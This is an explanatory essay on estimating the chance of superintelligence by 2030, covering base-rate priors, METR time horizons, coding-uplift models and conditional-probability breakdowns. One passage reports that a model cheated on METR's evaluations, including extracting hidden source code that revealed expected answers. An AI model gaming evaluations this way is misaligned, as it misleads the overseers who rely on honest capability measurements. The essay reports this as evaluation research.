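The rule looks much worse if you imagine applying it in 1956. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have rejected those figures. The rule also ignores how hard the task is, giving the same 5% for superintelligence, AGI, or any other machine that researchers have been failing to build since 1956.

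### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's report repairs the rule by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has yet built AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. He then estimates how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036, so the published results are not estimates for ASI or for 2030.

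If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, Davidson's method gives

P = m/(N + n + m − 1).

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule, which in 2020, after 64 years of failure and with 16 to go, gave 20%. With N = 300, Davidson's preferred value, it gives 16/379, or about 4%. (The full method has another input, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula uses his usual setting, and he finds that other reasonable settings change little.)

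To choose N, he compared AGI with four kinds of event. The last column below applies his formula to the end of 2030, counting from 1956.

| What AGI is compared with | Davidson's first-year chance | AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.1%; 1.1%; 3.3% |
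| One of several transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 2.3% |
| A development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.0% |
| A notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | 1.6% |

The first comparison alone allows answers that differ by a factor of 25. Davidson considers this comparison the most informative of the four, and bases it partly on 11 scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. All 11 are successes, so the list makes research look quicker and more reliable than it is, which he tries to correct for in his cautious estimate. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

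The start date also matters much less when the first-year chance is low. The next table gives the probability of success by the end of 2030 for several start dates. Davidson discusses the first four, and the last is invented to represent the view that serious work on superintelligence began only in 2020.

| Count from | Reason | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent rational thought in symbols | 1.0% | 0.6% |
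| 1945 | First digital computer | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | Invented example | 36.4% | 1.3% |

Under Laplace's rule, the run of failures is the only reason to doubt that success is near, so a forecaster who discards most of the failures becomes very optimistic. Someone who expected a long wait from the beginning learns little from 70 years without success, so ignoring some of those years barely changes their forecast.

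Readers objected to the report's comparisons as well as its arithmetic. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the report, argued that the same prior should then work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's second comparison is meant to deal with this problem. Scientific fields are trying to build many transformative things at once, and if each had a high chance of success, we should expect more technological revolutions than seems realistic. This argument limits the probability for any one of them, though Davidson says he puts very little trust in the exact limit.

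Another commenter, responding to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, argued that a "first trial" of building AGI isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson answers that one can ignore trials and think only about how long the whole project might take. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years. That is easier to think about, but it doesn't explain why a forecaster in 1956 should have said 299 years rather than 100 or 1,000.

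Superintelligence should get a lower starting probability than AGI because it is harder to build. Davidson notes that his most informative comparison would be less relevant to superintelligence, and he doesn't estimate a probability for it. On his website, he lists the time from human-level AI to superintelligence as a separate research topic.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. This assumes that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 101,000, which makes sense if each advance takes more work than the last.

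He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and estimated that AI was growing by about 11%. At that rate, AI research completes each 1% of growth about two and a half times as fast as a normal field. The 16 years to 2036 then count as about 40 ordinary years, and the 64 years of failure count as about 159. This raises the estimate from 4% to 8%.

He also counted 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He started from what $1 would buy in 1956 and ended with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that cost about $4.6 million to train. A dollar also bought about 100 billion times as much computing by then, so the total increase was about 59 doublings. For 2036 he considered a training run costing $100 million and another costing $100 billion, which imply roughly 11 and 21 further doublings.

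Part of the compute estimate comes from biology. One hypothesis gives an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which Davidson puts at 10²⁴ operations. Another gives an even chance by the time a run matches the computation of all animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³, about a third of the human brain figure. Davidson calls these hypotheses highly speculative, and using them raised his central compute estimate from about 10% to 15%.

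These are his published results for AGI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then combined the three methods. His central estimate gave each 30% of the initial weight and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He reduced the weight of any version that had given AGI a high probability of arriving before 2020, since it hadn't. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, the central estimate fell to 4.6%. That is the closest of his published results to a present-day estimate, but it covers the years to 2036 rather than 2030.

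Laplace's rule can also be applied by counting each doubling of computing power, instead of each year, as a trial. Computing power can grow several-fold in a year, so a few years can contain many trials. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power used in the largest training run has quadrupled every year since GPT-3 and will continue to do so until 2030. That adds 12 doublings between 2020 and 2026, for a total of about 71 since 1956, and leaves 8 more before the deadline. Laplace's rule then gives 1 − 72/80, or 10%. This is about twice the calendar figure because the four remaining years are about 5% of the time from 1956 to 2030 but contain about 10% of the doublings.

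The change is larger with Davidson's first-year chance of 1/300. He assumed that about five doublings of computing power do as much for progress as one doubling of total research effort, based on how quickly researchers had made image-recognition software more efficient. On that assumption, each year in which computing power grows fourfold counts as about six and a half ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from about 1% to about 5%. The rise is large because a forecaster who expected a long wait lowers the estimate only slightly for the extra past failures, while the extra future trials count almost in full.

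Counting this way makes the estimate depend on a guess about spending rather than the calendar. If computing power only doubled each year from 2020, the 5% estimate would fall to about 2.5%. The method also assumes that going from $1 of computing to $2 in 1956 was as likely to produce AGI as the most recent doubling. If that seems implausible, the count can start later, which raises the estimate.

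### The record of failed predictions

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned online catalogue, quotes many of the best-known failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That year I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

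Measuring how often AI predictions fail requires a broader sample than a catalogue of failures. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Expert predictions were often fifty years apart, and 21 of the 62 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is near enough to make the work seem important, but nobody will check it soon.

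The study found little support for another popular theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. The data are rough because Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year himself, taking the midpoint of any range. If a predictor gave a date only for superintelligence or partial AI, he used it without adjustment.

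Research on expertise gives reason to expect these poor results. People develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat and on which they quickly find out whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five well-known cases in detail, including the plans for the Dartmouth workshop. In a post about the paper, Armstrong listed among its lessons that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

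The failure of early AI predictions is good evidence against trusting a confident date just because an eminent person gave it. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is still far off. If experts say "twenty years" whether AI is close or distant, we can learn almost nothing about when it will arrive from their predictions, or from the fact that the early ones were wrong. By 1996, Simon and Newell's chess prediction had been wrong for 28 years. A sceptic could have cited it then as a reason to doubt that a computer would ever be champion, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion the following year.

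Laplace's rule already includes every year since 1956 in which AI fell short of what Simon or Minsky expected, so lowering the 5% further because their predictions failed would count the same failures twice. Davidson similarly concludes that the failures so far can't by themselves justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036, and that anyone who goes much lower must have thought from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

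### Base rates and visible trends

The record of failure supports staying close to the base rate. Nobody can test a detailed argument about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and earlier arguments of this kind persuaded some of the best people in the field. Ambitious research also tends to take decades. On this view, an unprecedented event calls for more reliance on base rates, because no earlier cases show which detailed arguments work. A forecaster who moves far from 5% needs some reason to think their argument is better than Minsky's was.

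The main reply is that counting years is a poor way to forecast when people can see the work progressing. Laplace's rule gives a year of slow computers and scarce funding the same weight as 2026. Davidson says that his method is less useful when one can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has risen steadily for decades, so a forecaster would use that trend rather than count the years in which the number had failed to reach some target.

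Considering the state of the technology can also lower the estimate. In 2021, Davidson thought it should do so for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near matching people at writing novels, running companies or doing scientific research. The next section uses measured capability trends to examine how much of that gap remains.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the growth of computing power to predict computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, hardware grew as he expected, but the abilities didn't follow. Armstrong and Sotala say that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, but not when it needs new ideas. Extrapolating computing power to a date for AI works only if no important idea is missing, and they found that many predictions of this type came with no argument that computing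 power would be enough.

The starting figure matters most when the evidence from trends is weak. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so someone who moves from 5% to 50% is claiming that what they know about current AI is 19 times as probable if superintelligence will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Someone who starts from the 1% that Davidson's calendar method gives for AGI would need evidence 99 times as probable to reach 50%.

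## Extrapolating trends and modelling automated AI research

Forecasters who put the chance of ASI by 2030 far above the base rate have usually extrapolated some measure of AI capability. They have to estimate how fast the measure is rising, what level the milestone requires, and how much the pace will change as AI takes over AI research. Only the rate of increase comes fairly directly from data. Most of these forecasts first predict when an easier milestone will arrive, usually the Automated Coder, and then separately estimate the time from there to ASI.

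### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend. METR gives AI agents software tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

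In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. METR had calculated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, puts it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives estimated doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

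The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any single test. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project took the current level as 161 and the rate of increase as 15 points a year. Technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This matches the recent horizon trend but provides little independent confirmation of it, because the conversion comes from the models that METR tested.

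The strongest models can now do most of METR's older tasks, which makes their estimated horizons sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

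The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At four months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the current horizon shifts a predicted date by only about five months. But the analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

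Increasing a time horizon by the same factor can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like the degrees on a thermometer. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the measure. A forecaster can still extrapolate a horizon or an index score without equal units, but has to know which value corresponds to the milestone being forecast.

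### From a horizon to a date

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If a working year is 2,000 hours, going from Mythos Preview's 4 hours in April 2026 to one year takes log₂(500), or about 9, doublings. At four months per doubling, an Automated Coder would arrive around April 2029.

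In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether the requirement might be as short as one month or as long as 100 years. This simple calculation gives January 2028 for one month and June 2031 for 100 years. The date also depends on the doubling time. With a requirement of one year, using the older doubling time of 196 days moves the date from April 2029 to early 2031.

It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others, as METR pointed out in January 2026. An agent with a three-year horizon on self-contained tasks could still be unable to do a project of that length that involves working with other people.

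A steady exponential can't continue forever if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, because the horizon would then be infinite. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a "superexponential" trend, in which successive doublings get faster. One version of the April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, all the doublings together take

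T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In a critique of the model, titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity at about the same date whatever the starting horizon, whether the agent can initially do only one-second tasks or a day's work.

The group's argument shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI is going to surpass people at everything, but not that it will bend before 2030. The choice between a superexponential and an exponential trend has a large effect on the forecast date. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential in December 2025 and kept his other inputs, his model's date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030.

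### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project introduced a method that avoids the infinite horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Let *U* be uplift now, *R* the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and *D* the doubling time of uplift minus 1. The wait is

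D × log₂[(R − 1)/(U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The table changes one input at a time. The eight-month doubling time and the 10x requirement are invented for illustration, and the other values come from the August update.

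| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Required uplift of 10x | 16 months | December 2027 |
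| Required uplift of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The required uplift is a guess, but errors in it change the forecast fairly little because the formula uses its logarithm. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage. Errors can also add up. With a present uplift of 1.2x, a doubling time of 8 months and a required uplift of 32x, an Automated Coder arrives in June 2031.

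Estimates of present uplift range from almost nothing to 4x, even though it should be the easiest input to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, which includes work that AI speeds up less than coding.

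The doubling time relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, doubling roughly every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and adjusting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because researchers he trusts thought growth was slower. If staff exaggerate this gain by a constant factor, the doubling time doesn't change. But the 1.25x was a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from the later survey. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were averaged.

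The AI Futures Project also extrapolated revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement would be more persuasive if different people had set the inputs. The group admits that it may have subconsciously chosen values to fit its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

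### Effective compute and biological anchors

The three-parameter model assumes a constant doubling time, while the full AI Futures Model calculates how the pace changes, using a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI explains in the documentation for its own model that a developer should be indifferent between twice as much computing power and software that uses existing computing power twice as efficiently. If a company's training compute grows fourfold in a year and its software becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

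Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used effective compute to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and converted expected improvements in algorithms into extra compute. Her median date was 2050. Davidson later built a model that used the same anchor but let AI speed up research before fully automating it. The model's date for AGI was 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), using more recent figures for compute and algorithms in Davidson's model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

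The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute, but it sets the amount needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating trends in time horizons, uplift or revenue rather than by comparison with the human brain. It argues that these trends are now more informative than that comparison, though it thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Its model assumes that the ECI rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

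### How automation feeds back into research

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is the rate at which a company can run experiments multiplied by its research taste. Experiments need both code and computing power, so AI that writes code faster lets the company run experiments faster, but only until computing power becomes the limit.

Software efficiency, *S*, then grows at a rate proportional to

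research effort / S^β,

where β measures how much harder further improvements become. If β is 1, a company whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Better software increases effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research taste, and that increases research effort. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

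The model behind *AI 2027* left out this growing difficulty. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely. It also overestimated how much AI systems short of full automation would speed up research, partly because of a programming error. With Lifland's inputs, the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder is five years later, and correcting these two problems accounts for about two of those years. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about one year, counting experiment compute as a limit added about one more, and various revised estimates added another. The group says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new data about AI did.

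AI's research taste rises along a scale based on human researchers. In August 2026 Lifland assumed that the best researchers get four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, which hardly affects the company's average taste, but the gain becomes much larger once AI is better than most of the staff.

### How the model produces a probability

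Each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain input. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from each range, simulates what follows, records when each milestone arrives, and repeats the process many times. If ASI arrives by the end of 2030 in 30% of the runs, the model's probability of ASI by then is 30%.

The three-parameter model can be used to run a very small simulation. Suppose present uplift is equally likely to be 1.2x, 2x or 4x, the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 8 months, and the required uplift is 20x. The nine combinations give waits of about 9, 13, 15, 21, 21, 23, 33, 34 and 53 months for an Automated Coder, which arrives before 2028 in three of them and before 2030 in eight. Even this crude simulation has a long right tail, since the shortest wait is 12 months below the median and the longest is 31 months above it.

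The model's probability covers only the uncertainty put into it. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and used 60% and 80% instead. After such adjustments, the median dates in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their 90th percentiles were 2030, 2050 and 2070. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the November revision has since replaced them.

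METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill, which makes the model easier to check. The note criticizes the AI Futures Model because changing one input, which determines how quickly later horizon doublings speed up, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It recommends more direct measures, such as uplift. Six months later, the AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight, which made its forecast less sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve but more dependent on what engineers say about their own productivity.

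### From automated research to ASI

Once AI has automated coding, the next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). How long reaching it takes depends on how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly that taste improves. After SAR, AI can do all the research without people, and the remaining question is how fast it can improve itself.

The returns to research effort largely decide this. Imagine that a company has automated its research and gets no more chips. Suppose that a tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies the AI's research taste by 10^k. Taste then grows in proportion to S^k, so the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

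S^k / S^β = S^(k−β).

If *k* is greater than β, each improvement in taste more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, and progress accelerates without extra chips or faster coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". If *k* is smaller than β, progress slows unless computing power grows.

With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, each doubling of AI's research uplift took 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they got faster at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

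These ratios greatly affect a forecast for 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that a SAR arrives on 1 January 2029, the first doubling takes six months, and ASI requires five doublings. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the five take about 17 months in total, and ASI arrives in May 2030. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take about 45 months, and ASI arrives in September 2032.

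In practice new chips would keep arriving, so the model can reach ASI even when improvements in taste alone would stall. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could also design better chips and help to build them, or concentrate on research that needs less computing power. These omissions are the main reason Lifland's 60% chance of ASI within three years of an Automated Coder was well above the model's 43%. His 30% for one year was close to the model's 26%, partly because improvements in hardware take longer.

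Training runs and experiments also take time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a company benefits from new algorithms only after training an AI system with them. This made very fast progress less likely. Halstead thought an idealised model might miss steps that have to happen in sequence, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI.

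Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report on a similar problem, which argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* researchers share the rest equally, the speed-up over one researcher is

1 / [s + (1 − s)/n].

If, for illustration, 10% of the research work had to be done in sequence, a million researchers would be less than ten times as fast as one. AI could raise that limit by doing the sequential steps faster, as long as those steps consist of thinking or coding. A training run that takes three months on the available chips would still take three months, unless better algorithms shortened it.

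If AI research is automated sooner, progress afterwards will probably be faster. Among Lifland's simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up more sharply than in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share in all simulations. In the model, inputs that make AI speed up coding research sooner also tend to make later progress faster. A forecaster who treated the date of automation and the speed of later progress as independent would therefore underestimate the probability of ASI by 2030. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real. He thinks a late start could lead to extremely fast progress, because companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then.

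### Benchmarks and real research

Naam accepts that AI has improved impressively on benchmarks but argues that they are weak evidence about research inside AI companies. He calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

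A fixed 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the recent pace it would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

The length of real-work tasks that agents can complete seems to be growing faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. That growth is compatible with METR's trend or with a somewhat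 slower one.

These results suggest that agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable. Low reliability matters less when an automatic test can easily detect failures and the agent can try again than when a person has to read everything the agent produces. In OpenAI's figures, success also varies by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. An Automated Coder would have to do well on all of a company's coding, including the parts agents are now worst at.

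ASI forecasts depend heavily on AI models' judgement, which is harder to test than their coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

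Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, are more favourable to AI, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste on a set of verifiable tasks. Both findings could be right. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so AI could reach expert level on checkable questions well before it makes a good research leader. If so, the wait between an Automated Coder and a SAR would be longer than the P-Zero result suggests.

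### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Evidence that AI research has sped up supports a strong feedback loop only if AI caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, more of the recent pace depends on continued investment, and forecasters should expect better AI to add less speed.

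A temporary change in training may also partly explain the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons have grown unusually fast since 2024 because companies greatly increased reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute, they can't keep expanding it faster than their total compute. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in December 2025, but in April 2026 he and his colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

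Growth in total computing power could also slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year because effective compute grows twelvefold, with training compute growing fourfold and software efficiency threefold. If training compute only doubled each year, effective compute would grow sixfold and the ECI would rise by about 11 points a year. If the time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI, it would then double every five and a half months instead of every four. Software progress would probably slow too, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

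The AI Futures Model already assumes that growth in compute will slow, but its figures for that slowdown stayed the same between December 2025 and August 2026. Halstead said in August that he expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had in December. Companies can't expand chip factories and power supplies as quickly as they can copy software, so a shortage that begins in 2028 could easily last past the end of 2030.

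## Breaking the estimate into conditional probabilities

Few people have a reliable intuition about the chance of ASI by 2030, but many have firmer views on narrower questions, such as whether AI will automate coding by 2028 or whether governments will restrict its development. Two rules of probability can combine answers to such questions into an overall estimate. Both use conditional probabilities, written P(B | A), which means the probability of B assuming A is true.

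The chain rule is for a sequence of steps that must all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028, a 60% chance that, if it does, a Superhuman AI Researcher follows by the end of 2029, and a 50% chance that, if both arrive on time, ASI follows by the end of 2030. These invented figures multiply to 21%, which is the probability that all three arrive on schedule. An Automated Coder might instead arrive in 2029 and lead to ASI within a year, so the chance of ASI by the end of 2030 is higher than 21%.

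The law of total probability is for alternative futures, only one of which will happen:

P(E) = P(E | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(E | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

The futures S₁, S₂ and so on must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. The answer is the average of the probabilities of superintelligence by 2030 in these futures, weighted by how likely each future is.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known use of the chain rule in this debate is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. The contest judges' own probabilities of AGI by that year ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

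The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already in use on a large scale for at most $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot body. They listed ten steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
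|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
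| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

Later events bear on four of the five technical steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the algorithms were missing something fundamental, because AI still couldn't drive reliably, replace radiologists or simulate a worm with 302 neurons. AI agents can now do software tasks that take skilled people many hours. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers. These results justify a figure above 60%, though they come from coding and mathematics and have little to do with driving.

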